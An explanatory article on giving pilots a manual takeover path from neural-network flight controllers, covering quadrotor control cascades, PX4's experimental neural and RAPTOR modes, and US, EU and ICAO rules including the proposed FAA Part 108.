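# Manual override for learned flight controllers: why aircraft need a pilot takeover path and what it costs

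## How flight control is layered and what flying by hand means

A flight controller is the computer and software that turn a destination or a pilot's stick movements into commands for an aircraft's motors or control surfaces. Engineers usually build it as a chain of simple controllers, each of which sets the next one's target. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to do some or all of this work through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that runs mostly in simulation. Such a network can fly a drone to a waypoint very well but have no input for a pilot to steer it. A manual override is the equipment and software that let a person take control from the network in flight. Its design depends on how flight control is layered, because the person's commands have to enter the chain at one of the layers.

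### The control cascade of a quadrotor

A quadrotor has four propellers of fixed pitch, so its controller can change only the speeds of the four motors. Speeding up all four makes the aircraft climb. Speeding up the two on the right and slowing the two on the left rolls it to the left, and speeding up one diagonal pair while slowing the other turns the nose, as the open-source autopilot project ArduPilot explains in *What is a MultiCopter and How Does it Work?*. The aircraft must lean before it can travel sideways. Turning a waypoint into motor speeds therefore takes several steps, and the usual design, called a control cascade, gives each step its own controller.

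PX4, another open-source autopilot, sets out a standard version of the cascade in its *Controller Diagrams*. To illustrate with round figures, suppose a drone hovers 5 metres south of its waypoint.

The position controller receives the waypoint and the drone's estimated position. It multiplies the distance between them by a fixed gain to get a velocity, caps it at a set limit, and passes it to the next controller as a setpoint (the value that controller must reach). With a gain of 1 per second, a waypoint 5 metres to the north gives a setpoint of 5 metres per second northward.

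The velocity controller compares that setpoint with the drone's actual velocity, here zero, and computes an acceleration. It is a PID controller, which means its output is the sum of three terms: one proportional to the current error; one proportional to the error accumulated over time, which cancels a steady wind; and one proportional to the error's rate of change, which damps the motion. In this example, the output is 3 metres per second squared, northward.

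The rotors push only along the aircraft's own vertical axis, so the next step converts the acceleration into an attitude (the aircraft's orientation) and a total thrust. Here the drone must lean about 17 degrees and produce about 5 percent more thrust than in a hover. When the motors cannot supply all the thrust required, PX4 prioritizes the vertical part. If the vertical part is T_z and the maximum thrust is T_max, the horizontal part can be at most √(T_max² − T_z²). A drone that needs 80 percent of its maximum thrust to stay up has at most 60 percent available for moving sideways.

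The attitude controller multiplies the 17-degree error by a gain, perhaps 6 per second, and outputs a target body rate of about 100 degrees per second in pitch. Body rates are the speeds of rotation about the aircraft's own three axes. The body-rate controller compares the target rates with the gyroscopes' readings and computes the twisting force needed to reach them. Finally, control allocation divides the thrust and twisting force among the motors. The rear pair speeds up, the front pair slows down, and the nose drops.

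The control layers all run many times a second, and the lower ones have to respond quickly. *Modelling and Control of a Large Quadrotor Robot* (Pounds, Mahony and Corke, 2010) describes a 4-kilogram quadrotor whose heavy rotors took 0.2 seconds to respond to a change of command, a delay that alone made the aircraft uncontrollable. Feedback control of the motors cut the delay to 0.05 seconds, and the aircraft flew. The fast controllers that keep the aircraft stable form the inner loop, and the slower ones that decide where it goes form the outer loop. A person can do the outer loop's work, but nobody can balance four motors by hand as fast as the inner loop does.

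### How a fixed-wing aircraft differs

An aeroplane's height and speed are linked. Raising the nose gains height but loses speed, while opening the throttle adds to both. PX4 therefore treats height and speed as forms of energy. Thrust minus drag is roughly mg(V̇/g + γ), where m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravitational acceleration, V̇ is the rate at which airspeed changes and γ is the angle of climb. Surplus thrust can make the aircraft accelerate, climb or do both, depending on the pitch angle. The outer loop therefore uses the throttle to control total energy and the pitch angle to divide it between height and speed.

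Most aeroplanes bank to turn because they cannot sustain a turn on the rudder alone. The controller calculates the yaw rate that keeps the aircraft from slipping sideways. At 20 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, that rate is about 14 degrees per second.

Below that, attitude and body-rate controllers work much as they do in a quadrotor, but they move ailerons, elevators and rudder. The force from these surfaces grows with the square of airspeed, so a controller tuned at 20 metres per second should scale its corrections to 64 percent at 25 metres per second and to 178 percent at 15. PX4 does this scaling using the airspeed sensor and doesn't do it without one.

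For a human pilot, the most important difference between aircraft is what happens when the computer stops. A conventional aeroplane is stable because of its shape. A downward force on the tail balances the lift of the wing, though this adds some drag. A pilot can fly the aeroplane through cables and rods, and it glides if the motor quits.

### What "manual" means

A quadrotor has no such natural stability. According to ArduPilot, multicopters need an onboard computer for stable flight. Many modern fighters also need one because they are deliberately designed to be unstable, which lets them turn harder and waste less lift on the tail.

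The YF-16, prototype of the F-16 fighter, is the classic case of an aircraft built without mechanical backup controls. Anderson explains the reasoning of its manufacturer, General Dynamics, in *Development of an Active Fly-by-Wire Flight Control System*. The earlier F-111 had kept mechanical controls so that a pilot could fly home after an electronic failure. A mechanical backup would have been useless in the YF-16 because no pilot could control the unstable aircraft without the computer. The designers therefore concentrated on four parallel electronic channels instead. The pilot pushes on a stick that barely moves, sensors turn the force into electrical signals, and the computer combines them with its own measurements to move the control surfaces.

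The experimental X-29, which had forward-swept wings and flew from 1984 to 1992, was even less stable. Its computers sent up to 40 corrections a second to the control surfaces, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). This work was shared by three digital computers, each with an analog backup. Test pilots still reported that the aircraft handled well.

Those pilots were flying by hand in the ordinary sense, even though a computer was moving every control surface. "Manual" therefore means that a person supplies the setpoint at some layer of the cascade. The controllers below that layer keep working, and those above it are bypassed. PX4's manual modes work this way: depending on the mode, the software bypasses the outer loop and sends the stick input to a lower layer.

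PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* and *Mode Requirements* list the flight modes for a quadrotor. The table arranges them by layer and adds moving the control surfaces directly, which is possible only on a fixed-wing aircraft. Every row except the top one also needs a working stick and, on a drone, a radio link.

| Layer and usual mode | What the person commands | What must work on board | Skill |
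|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint (Mission) | A place or a route | Gyroscopes, estimates of attitude and height, position on the globe | Planning; no stick flying |
| Velocity (Position mode) | Movement over the ground, rate of climb, rate of turn | Gyroscopes, estimates of attitude and height, position relative to a starting point | Lowest of the stick modes; on release the drone brakes and holds its place |
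| Attitude with height hold (Altitude mode) | Angle of lean, rate of climb, rate of turn | Gyroscopes, attitude estimate, barometer or range sensor | Low, but the pilot must correct for wind |
| Attitude (Stabilized mode) | Angle of lean, rate of turn, throttle | Gyroscopes, attitude estimate | Considerable; the pilot holds both height and position |
| Body rate (Acro mode) | Three rates of rotation, throttle | Gyroscopes | Highest for a quadrotor |
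| Control surfaces (fixed-wing Manual mode) | Deflection of each surface, throttle | No motion sensors | Highest for an aeroplane |

The lower rows are hard to fly because centring the stick does not level the aircraft. In Acro mode it only stops the rotation, so a drone on its side stays on its side and falls. Full stick commands two complete turns a second under the default settings in PX4's *Acro Mode (Multicopter)*. ArduPilot's *Acro Mode* warns learners to expect several crashes.

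The modes that almost anyone can fly are also the least robust to sensor failure, because they depend on the most sensors. PX4 will not enter a mode unless the aircraft meets its requirements. If a drone loses its position estimate, Position mode becomes unavailable, and the pilot is left with modes that take more practice. The same loss may well be what disrupted the automatic controller in the first place.

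### Learned policies

A policy is a function that turns what the aircraft senses into a command. For an aircraft that flies to waypoints, the policy is a = π(o, g), where o is the observation (readings such as velocity, attitude and body rates), g is the goal, which is the waypoint, and a is the action, which is the command. In the learned controllers discussed here, π is a neural network whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights.

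Reinforcement learning sets those weights using a reward, a score r that the designer defines for each moment of flight. A typical reward rises as the drone nears its goal and falls when its commands change abruptly. The training program flies the drone many times in simulation and adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (unrelated to the climb angle above) lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more. What the designer leaves out of the reward can also matter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may learn to hover in simulation by switching its motors rapidly between extremes, which real motors cannot do, so the real drone crashes.

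Designers usually freeze the weights before flight, so the network that flies is the one they tested. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes NASA's trials of a network that kept adapting in the air, flown on a crewed, modified F-15 between 2006 and 2008. The network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. Results were mixed when control surfaces failed, and interaction between the pilot and the adapting controller sometimes made the aircraft roll back and forth.

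A policy can replace any part of the cascade, and an end-to-end policy replaces all of it. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) describes an early policy that came close to this. Its network took 18 numbers describing the drone's position, orientation and motion, and output four rotor thrusts. A conventional attitude controller with low gains ran alongside it, and the motors received the sum of the two outputs. On a real quadrotor, this arrangement followed waypoints and recovered after a person threw the drone into the air upside down at 5 metres per second. PX4's *Neural Networks* describes an experimental module whose network replaces the whole cascade, including control allocation.

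A modular policy sends commands to an existing inner loop. Huang and colleagues trained policies at five levels, with outputs ranging from a position down to the thrust of each rotor. They recommend the thrust-and-body-rate command, which sets one total thrust and three rates of rotation for the autopilot's own body-rate controller to carry out. They preferred it because the flight looked steadier and more natural by eye, and they also cite earlier comparisons that favour it, although it did not always train fastest or earn the highest reward. Under a modular policy, a conventional inner loop runs throughout the flight, so a pilot taking over could supply its setpoints from a stick as readily as the network does. An end-to-end policy leaves no such loop in use.

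### Four acts of intervention

People who ask for "human control" of such an aircraft may have any of four acts in mind.

One option is to give the policy a new goal, which changes g but leaves π in control. In Huang and colleagues' hovering task, the network's input is the difference between the drone's current state and the desired one, so an operator can send the drone somewhere else by changing the desired state in flight. This method is simple, but it works only while the policy is flying properly, because a policy that has begun to oscillate will continue to do so on the way to the new waypoint.

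When the policy is switched off, something else must immediately fly the aircraft. Huang and colleagues include software that passes control between the network and conventional PID controllers, which handle takeoff and hover before the network starts. A simpler controller kept ready to replace the policy is called a fallback controller. Without one, a quadrotor falls when the policy is switched off. A fallback controller can hold the drone in a hover or bring it home without a pilot at the sticks. Either a person or a runtime monitor (software that checks the policy's behaviour in flight) can trigger the switch.

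Taking over by hand requires a stick, a link, a working inner loop and a person ready to supply setpoints continuously. By default, moving the sticks in a PX4 multicopter's autonomous modes switches it to Position mode, but according to older documentation, a fixed-wing aircraft ignores the same movement. In PX4's *Manual Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, however, the pilot's commands travel through a separate safety processor, so the pilot keeps control of the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder even if the main computer's software fails. A quadrotor cannot have an equivalent because a computer must still balance it.

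The last option is to end the flight by cutting the motors or firing a parachute, which sacrifices the aircraft to limit where it comes down and how hard. COEX's *Flight modes*, instructions for a programmable drone, assigns a transmitter switch to an emergency motor stop. PX4 also has a termination state that users cannot select; the autopilot enters it automatically when it has no other responses to a failure left. A kill switch may satisfy a requirement that a person be able to stop the aircraft, but it does not let that person steer around a crowd.

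An operator can already change the goal of a learned controller that only navigates, and engineers can add a fallback controller and a motor cutoff without changing the network. Letting a pilot fly by hand requires more, and people disagree about whether such a controller needs a manual mode and whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

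## Why a controller trained only to navigate cannot be flown by hand

The open-source autopilot PX4 gained an experimental neural flight mode in July 2025, and the mode's history shows why a controller that navigates well may give a pilot no way to fly by hand. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, built at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology so that researchers could try neural controllers on ordinary flight-control boards. PX4's release notes for version 1.17 present the mode as a tool for research and bench testing, not a replacement for the production controllers.

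### The network and its training

The network is small. It takes in 15 numbers, passes them through hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and puts out four numbers, one for each motor. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. Apart from some rescaling, the whole controller is

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), a = W₃h₂ + b₃

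where x is the list of inputs and a the four motor commands. The matrices W and constants b hold about 3,200 numbers, which training sets. After that, the motor commands depend only on x, and PX4's documentation gives its contents in full.

| Input | How many numbers | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Position error: waypoint minus current position | 3 | Position estimate |
| Orientation: the first two rows of a rotation matrix | 6 | Attitude estimate |
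| Velocity | 3 | Velocity estimate, which usually relies on the same sensors as position |
| Body rates | 3 | Gyroscopes |

The controller receives the waypoint only as a position error. It has no input for a desired bank angle, turn rate, heading or throttle setting.

Hegre and colleagues trained the network in simulation to fly to a position and stay there. The reward had terms for errors in position and orientation, for linear and angular velocity, for the size of the motor commands and for abrupt changes in them. No term compared the drone's motion with a stick command.

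The flight test followed the same plan. A 1.2-kilogram quadrotor flew in a room where motion-capture cameras measured its position. It took off in PX4's conventional Position mode, and the operators switched to the network in mid-air. A separate program then sent it waypoints around a square, and the operators switched back to Position mode to land. Hegre and colleagues found that position and velocity closely matched the simulation. The motor commands matched less well, which they attributed to poor estimates of how quickly the motors respond. The flight was a fair test of navigation, but it did not involve the sticks while the network was flying.

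### What happened when people asked for manual control

When the developers submitted the module to PX4, a reviewer noted that attitude control was missing. One of the developers replied that the controller did not take attitude setpoints as input and that the reward gave attitude little weight.

There is a good reason to give it little weight. A quadrotor has to lean in order to travel, so a heavy penalty on leaning would make it a poor navigator. PX4's other learned controller, RAPTOR, has a published reward that shows how far designers can take this. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, score each moment of flight as

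r = −‖p‖ − 0.2 arccos(1 − |q_z|) − ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ + 1.5

and subtract a further 100 if the drone leaves the permitted range of states. Here p is the distance from the target in metres, aₜ − aₜ₋₁ is the change in the motor commands, and q_z is a component of the orientation that grows as the nose turns away from its target heading. By this formula, pointing 90 degrees off course costs about as much as being 25 centimetres out of place. Leaning, by itself, costs nothing. The policy learns to lean whenever that brings it nearer the target, and it never learns to hold an angle because somebody asked for one.

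The developers of the PX4 module added a form of stick control. In *Issues with X500 pre-trained neural network*, a thread on PX4's forum, a user describes trying it in simulation. Roll, pitch and height responded very slowly, yaw did not respond at all, and the motor commands showed high-frequency vibration. A developer replied that the poor response was expected, because the sticks only moved the waypoint and the team had trained the network to be a bit sluggish, for safety, and had not trained it to follow yaw setpoints. He said the vibration happened sometimes and that tuning could reduce it. The team had added manual control at the last minute for playing around in simulation, and he called it "more of a demo than a useable flight mode".

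The network that comes with PX4 does not accept manual attitude commands, although the official documentation suggests that it does. PX4's *Neural Network Control* compares the two learned controllers in a table, where the row for using a remote control with the network has a tick and the words "Manual attitude commands" for this module. The entry was still there in August 2026. Yet PX4's *NeuralControl (UORB message)*, which defines the log of the network's inputs and outputs, still listed the same 15 inputs in July 2026, and the release notes for version 1.18 mention no change to the module. Perhaps the entry refers to the stick control that moves the waypoint, or to networks that users might train themselves with other inputs. An assessor who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that the aircraft has a manual mode.

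### Commands that are not among the inputs

If the network's input x does not include the stick position u, moving the stick does not change the motor commands. Without retraining, the stick can affect the network's commands only if other software uses it to alter one of the 15 numbers the network receives. The position error is the easy one to alter because, as PX4's *Neural Network Module* explains, the target comes from the position fields of an ordinary setpoint message, which any other program can update.

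Steering by moving the waypoint does not feel like flying. Suppose full stick moves the waypoint north at 1 metre per second, and the drone flies towards it at half the remaining distance per second. One second after the pilot pushes the stick, the waypoint has moved a metre and the drone about 20 centimetres. If the pilot keeps pushing, the drone settles 2 metres behind the waypoint, and it still has those 2 metres to travel when the pilot lets go. A faster policy would shorten the lag, but the pilot would still control only the destination, and the network would decide how to get there.

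Heading can be handled in a similar way if the policy has learned to hold one. Eschmann and colleagues set RAPTOR's goal by offsetting its observations so that the drone's target position reads as zero. Likewise, rotating the frame of reference by 30 degrees makes a policy that tries to face "north" turn the nose by 30 degrees. Both methods work because a quadrotor flies the same way wherever it is and whichever way it points.

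Manipulating the network's inputs cannot make the drone hold a bank angle, because gravity makes a banked drone slide sideways. If software subtracts 20 degrees from the measured bank, the network will level the false reading, and the real drone will bank 20 degrees and start to slide. The velocity and position inputs then show a growing error, and the network leans back to remove it, so the pilot gets a lurch rather than a steady bank. A designer can therefore manipulate the inputs to change where the drone goes, and sometimes which way it faces, but not to provide the attitude or body-rate control that a pilot would want in an emergency.

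### Commands that were not part of the training

A sixteenth input for the stick is easy to add, but the network must be trained to respond to it correctly. Each step of training changes a first-layer weight by an amount proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If the stick input is zero throughout training, its 64 weights keep their random starting values. When a pilot later moves the stick, 64 hidden units shift by random amounts. Pushing the stick right might roll the drone left, raise the thrust, or do very little. Some training programs shrink unused weights towards zero, in which case the stick would do nothing, which is safer than a random response.

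Even an input that varied in training can reach values that training never covered. The best evidence on this comes from RAPTOR and is mixed. RAPTOR sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate network to fly each one, and then trained a single network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. This network's memory lets it infer the properties of an unfamiliar aircraft from how the aircraft responds. It flew 10 real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

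Much of what the finished policy did was outside its training. The 1,000 original networks were trained in simulations that ended whenever the drone exceeded 2 metres per second, but the policy regained control of a real drone that a pilot had accelerated to 4.5 metres per second. It also flew steadily with four mismatched propellers, although every drone in training had four identical ones. It kept control of a simulated quadrotor whose thrust was 12 times its weight, compared with a maximum of 5 times in training, but the height error was substantial. On figure-eight courses faster than they could follow, some of the smallest drones remained stable but overshot so far that the figure was barely recognisable.

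These results are evidence against the common view that a network fails as soon as it leaves its training conditions. They are weaker evidence about how a network would handle pilot commands, because every test changed the aircraft or the flight path but kept the same task of flying to a point or following a moving one. A network that can fly with an unfamiliar propeller still hasn't been trained to hold a bank angle. A pilot also needs to know beforehand what the stick will do, but in these experiments only testing could show which departures from training were harmless.

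A neural network policy can be flown by hand if its designers decide on that before training. Eschmann and colleagues compare RAPTOR with an earlier learned policy that takes a thrust-and-body-rate command as input, which a pilot could supply directly with a stick.

### Losing the position estimate

PX4's comparison table gives RAPTOR a cross for manual control, with the note "GPS/MoCap" (MoCap is motion capture). The controller's documentation page, PX4's *RAPTOR*, lists its inputs as position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. Without satellite navigation, motion-capture cameras or a substitute, the controller has no reliable source of position and linear velocity.

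When that source fails, a conventional cascade loses only its upper layers, and a pilot who can see the drone can do the work of those layers by eye. An end-to-end policy has no separate control layers. In the PX4 network, 6 of the 15 inputs depend on the position and velocity estimates, and the network's first layer mixes them with the other nine before any motor commands are produced. A false velocity estimate of 1 metre per second makes the network tilt the drone to counter movement that isn't happening.

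If the software set those six inputs to zero, the network would respond as it does when hovering at its waypoint, and would probably keep the drone roughly level. But nothing would correct its height, so a small error in thrust would send it steadily up or down, and it would drift with the wind. RAPTOR would also lose information it uses to infer what kind of aircraft it is flying. Eschmann and colleagues found that it relies too heavily on changes in velocity for this. Several of their drones bobbed slowly up and down when the velocity measurements came straight from the motion-capture system, and the researchers reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying those measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They also name GPS drift as a likely source of trouble, and propose training with noisier velocities and adding accelerometer readings.

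PX4 has safeguards for related problems. If setpoints stop arriving for 200 milliseconds, its RAPTOR module takes the drone's current position as its target, which covers a broken command link but still requires knowing the position. A developer can also make a position estimate an entry requirement for a neural mode, but that protects only a drone that has not yet switched to the network. Version 1.18 can combine up to four external sources of position and can trigger a failsafe when too few satellite receivers have a good fix. Extra sources make it less likely that the drone will lose its position, but they do not help the policy work once that happens. If it happens near people or buildings, an operator would very much want to fly the drone by hand.

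### Whether a separate manual mode is enough

Hegre and colleagues would not see any of this as a reason to change the network. The neural controller is a separate flight mode and the conventional controllers are still on board, so in their view a network that a pilot can fly would duplicate something the aircraft already has. Because an operator can switch back to the conventional controllers at any time, a researcher can train a network for one narrow job without teaching it to take off or land, and can test it even on expensive hardware.

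This is persuasive for test flights. PX4 recommends first trying RAPTOR with a spring-loaded switch. The pilot takes off in Stabilized mode, holds the switch to engage the policy for a split second, and releases it to regain manual control. The developers report no crashes in their experiments. This setup requires no changes to the network, and many drone pilots already know Stabilized mode.

How much a takeover helps depends on which mode the pilot gets back. Hegre and colleagues returned to Position mode, which was reasonable in a room full of cameras but would not have been available if the cameras had failed. Stabilized mode does not need the cameras. But if the gyroscopes or the attitude estimate is wrong, the conventional controllers receive the same bad data as the network, so switching to them does not help.

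The neural controller and its replacement also run on the same computer. On the board that Hegre and colleagues used, the neural controller runs about 650 times a second and takes 138 microseconds each time, or roughly 9 percent of the processor's time. That leaves plenty of time for other tasks, but a crash of the main flight software would stop both controllers. In PX4's fixed-wing Manual mode, a safety processor guards against this, but it does not help a quadrotor.

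After a motor or propeller is damaged, a pilot who switches from an adaptive policy to a conventional cascade may find the drone harder to control. RAPTOR adjusts to the aircraft it is flying, while a conventional cascade uses gains tuned for an intact one. RAPTOR's published results don't include a test of such a switch, but its flights with mismatched propellers make the problem a serious possibility.

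Finally, the conventional controller must be able to recover from wherever the policy has left the drone. The Crazyflie, one of the small quadrotors in the RAPTOR tests, can produce about 1.75 times its own weight in thrust. No controller can hold its height when it is banked beyond about 55 degrees, so after a takeover at a steeper angle it loses height until it is closer to level. The split-second trials that PX4 recommends limit this danger, because a policy that has flown for half a second has had little time to put the drone in a dangerous state. An operator who lets the policy fly a whole mission loses that protection, and needs enough height to recover and a switch that works quickly.

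## What the rules require of a pilot's control, and aircraft built without it

Aviation law requires manual controls in airliners, but for most drones it requires only that a person be able to redirect or end the flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules for long-distance drones that would rule out stick control, although an operator would want a stick if a drone lost its position near a crowd.

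### Airliners

Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness rules, set out in the FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022), requires that each pilot have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power automatically. The autopilot's disconnect control must be on each pilot's control wheel "or equivalent", and the autothrust's must be on the thrust levers. Pilots must be able to reach these controls while operating the wheel and levers, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot already has a hand on the wheel and can fly manually.

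The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disconnect on command. Section 25.1309, the general rule that governs this assessment, requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, the usual limit is one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's guidance on section 25.1329, *AC 25.1329-1C*, also covers alternative means of disconnecting the autopilot. Other paragraphs of section 25.1329 limit how much the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disconnects, require a warning that the pilots can both see and hear, and prohibit an autopilot that becomes dangerous when a pilot overpowers it. The European counterpart, CS 25.1329, is nearly identical.

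These rules deal with the switch. The requirement that the pilot have adequate control after switching comes from elsewhere in the same code, chiefly section 25.143, under which an airliner must be safely controllable and manoeuvrable in every phase of flight without exceptional skill or strength. This requirement applies well down the control cascade. On a modern Airbus in normal operation, the sidestick commands a rate of roll and a vertical acceleration, and computers move the surfaces, much as they did in the YF-16. A policy that accepts only waypoints could at most be one mode of such an aircraft's autopilot, not the only controller on board.

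### Small drones in the United States

Part 107 of the federal aviation rules governs most non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), normally within the pilot's sight. Under section 107.19, the remote pilot in command "must have the ability to direct the small unmanned aircraft" so that it complies with the rest of Part 107 (eCFR, the federal government's online code). The word "direct" could mean steering with a stick or merely choosing a destination.

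The FAA chose the looser meaning in its guidance on the rule, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (2016), which lets the pilot direct the drone either by hand or through commands to its automation. Commands to climb, descend, land, return home or go to a new waypoint all count. PX4's experimental neural controller accepts new waypoints, and PX4's conventional modes can land the drone, so an aircraft with this controller could meet the requirement even if the pilot can't steer the network with the sticks.

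Other texts suggest a stricter reading. According to a legal analysis published by the National Academies, a small drone needs a working command link even on a fully autonomous flight, because the remote pilot must be able to take "direct command" to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft. Section 107.12 is stricter still but applies to a narrower case. As reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*, it lets a person without a certificate handle the controls only if a supervising pilot can "immediately take direct control of the flight". A neural network does not legally count as such a person. If the drone has no manual controls, the supervisor could perhaps comply by taking the tablet from the uncertified person, but a training school would be unwise to rely on that.

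Part 107 sets no time limit for the drone's response, but the duty to give way implies one. A helicopter approaching at 60 metres per second will arrive about 17 seconds after the operator notices it a kilometre away. In that time, a drone that descends at 3 metres per second can drop 50 metres if the operator acts at once, but only about 20 metres if the operator first spends ten seconds finding the right menu. A waypoint interface that meets the wording of the rule may still be too slow for the drone to give way in time, particularly with a policy as sluggish as the one PX4 users tried to steer.

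Section 107.19 also makes the remote pilot responsible for ensuring that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". If a policy needs a position estimate to fly properly, losing that estimate could cause a loss of control, so the pilot has to plan for it. The plan doesn't have to include manual control. Keeping people out from under the flight path would be enough.

### Drones in the European Union

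The EU regulates drones as products through Regulation 2019/945 and their flights through Regulation 2019/947, which defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a drone that follows a programmed route while a pilot stands ready to intervene is "automatic", and it does not become autonomous if the radio link fails during the flight. The type of software makes no difference, so a drone flown by a neural network is still automatic if someone can redirect it.

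How much a pilot must be able to intervene by law depends on the risk of the flight. The "open" category covers light drones flown low and in sight without prior authorisation. Their remote pilots must be able to maintain control except during a lost link, and autonomous operation is not allowed. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, where operators usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. These flights can be autonomous, but the operator must ensure that a person or system carries out the duties a remote pilot would have had. Aircraft that carry people need certification.

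The product rules in Regulation 2019/945 sort drones into classes from C0 to C6. A C1 drone may have a mode in which it follows its pilot, as long as the pilot can regain control. Class C4, which suits model aircraft, allows no automatic control modes apart from stabilisation and help after a lost link, so it excludes a policy that navigates to waypoints.

Drones in classes C5 and C6 are for certain flights in the specific category, including some beyond the pilot's sight. Except for tethered C5 drones, they must have a system that lets the pilot end the flight independently of the automatic flight controls. The system must force the drone down and prevent it from moving horizontally under power.

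### International flights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for flights between countries, bases its position on Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, under which a pilotless aircraft may not fly over a country without that country's special authorisation. ICAO's standards for uncrewed aircraft centre on *remotely piloted* aircraft, which a pilot controls from a station on the ground. Its 2015 manual on these aircraft does not cover aircraft whose flight a pilot cannot influence.

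ICAO defines a remote pilot as someone who manipulates the flight controls "as appropriate", which allows control by keyboard. ICAO requires a responsible person who can manage the flight, and changing the route or height would count as managing it. ICAO addresses its standards to governments, so a manufacturer meets them through a national authority, which may require more.

### The proposal to leave the stick out

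The rules discussed so far either require or permit manual control, but the FAA's proposed Part 108 moves away from it. The agency published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), on 7 August 2025 to make routine long-distance flights possible without individual waivers or exemptions. It covers package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses, with drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms).

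The relevant provision is section 108.810, on "simplified user interaction". *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), from the drone news site DroneXL, quotes the FAA's explanation. The FAA would not permit designs that rely on a person's manual control through rudder pedals, a stick, a yoke or a throttle, including the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be acceptable only for simple commands, such as a change of airspeed, altitude or heading. A person could therefore supply setpoints to the outer loop of the control cascade but not to the inner loop. For example, a supervisor could tell the drone to turn 30 degrees left but not to bank 30 degrees.

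A "flight coordinator" would give those commands and would not need an FAA pilot certificate. According to DroneXL, five hours' experience on the type of drone within the past year would be enough, and one coordinator could supervise several drones if the manufacturer allowed it. The role would be required only if the manufacturer's instructions called for it, so some drones might fly with nobody watching them. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* nevertheless lists the coordinator as one of two positions that operators of higher-risk flights would have to fill. The other is an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security.

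In return, the drone would need automation that keeps it in stable flight in normal and abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failure, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the pilot training company Pilot Institute.

The FAA's reasoning, in passages quoted by DroneXL, starts with the industry's growing reliance on technology rather than human intervention for safe flight, which it attributes partly to drones having no responsible person on board. Part 107 manages risk by testing what the pilot knows, because small drones depend heavily on hand flying. Part 108 would instead give most of the pilot's functions to the aircraft's systems and hold the operating company responsible for the result.

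Manufacturers' reliance on automation is a reason to think a pilot unnecessary on an ordinary flight, but it is little reason to think so when the automation fails. The rest of the proposal supplies a better reason to leave out manual controls. A coordinator with five hours' experience, no skills test and several drones to watch is the wrong person to fly one by joystick, especially when the aircraft is out of sight and weighs as much as a small car. If the FAA wants a system that works without trained pilots, it makes sense to leave out controls that only a trained pilot can use safely.

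The FAA has already accepted a version of this idea for aircraft with people on board. Under MOSAIC, its 2025 reform of the rules for light aircraft, a manufacturer can have an aeroplane designated as having "simplified flight controls". The pilot can direct the flight path but cannot move individual control surfaces or adjust the power directly. The design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does and let the pilot quickly break off or safely alter the flight.

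It is not entirely clear whether Part 108 would forbid a control stick kept only for emergencies. The FAA's explanation excludes designs that "rely on manual control", and a drone that normally flies itself does not obviously rely on its emergency stick. But the next sentence limits even buttons and knobs to simple commands, which suggests that the FAA wants the coordinator to have no access to lower-level control. Most of the industry has read the explanation in that stricter way, and a designer would be rash to assume otherwise.

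### What the industry objects to

According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the public comments, industry groups and many operators thought the proposal effectively ruled out traditional control by a pilot. Their complaints overlap, but they want different things.

Some objections are mainly about existing fleets. The Chinese manufacturer DJI argues in *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* that the rule would exclude most drones now in use, including those that police send to emergencies, because crews often need to switch between automated flight and manual control. It would also exclude DJI's own docking stations and fleet software, which automate much of the work but keep a pilot in the loop. Sugahara, an industry speaker, said in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* that operators would have to buy completely new drones. DJI has an obvious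 commercial interest here, but crews do switch between the two modes, and some tasks, such as inspecting a damaged roof, are difficult to do by typing in headings.

DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025) describes a proposal from six drone groups, including Pilot Institute, for a separate regulatory path for flights with a human pilot. A certificated pilot would fly with a standard controller or along simple programmed routes, after passing an extra test and gaining ten hours' experience on each type of drone. The pilot could fly up to half a mile away without an observer, and up to two miles with an observer or a ground-based system for detecting other aircraft. Farm drones would stay below 50 feet, and "shielded" flights would stay within 200 feet of a structure, trees or terrain, where crewed aircraft are rare. These drones would not need the airworthiness approval that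 Part 108 requires.

The groups were willing to keep most of Part 108 for fully autonomous drones. They asked the FAA only to allow aircraft that people fly as well, not to require manual controls on every delivery drone. Their plan therefore offers no support for adding a manual mode to a learned controller designed to work without one.

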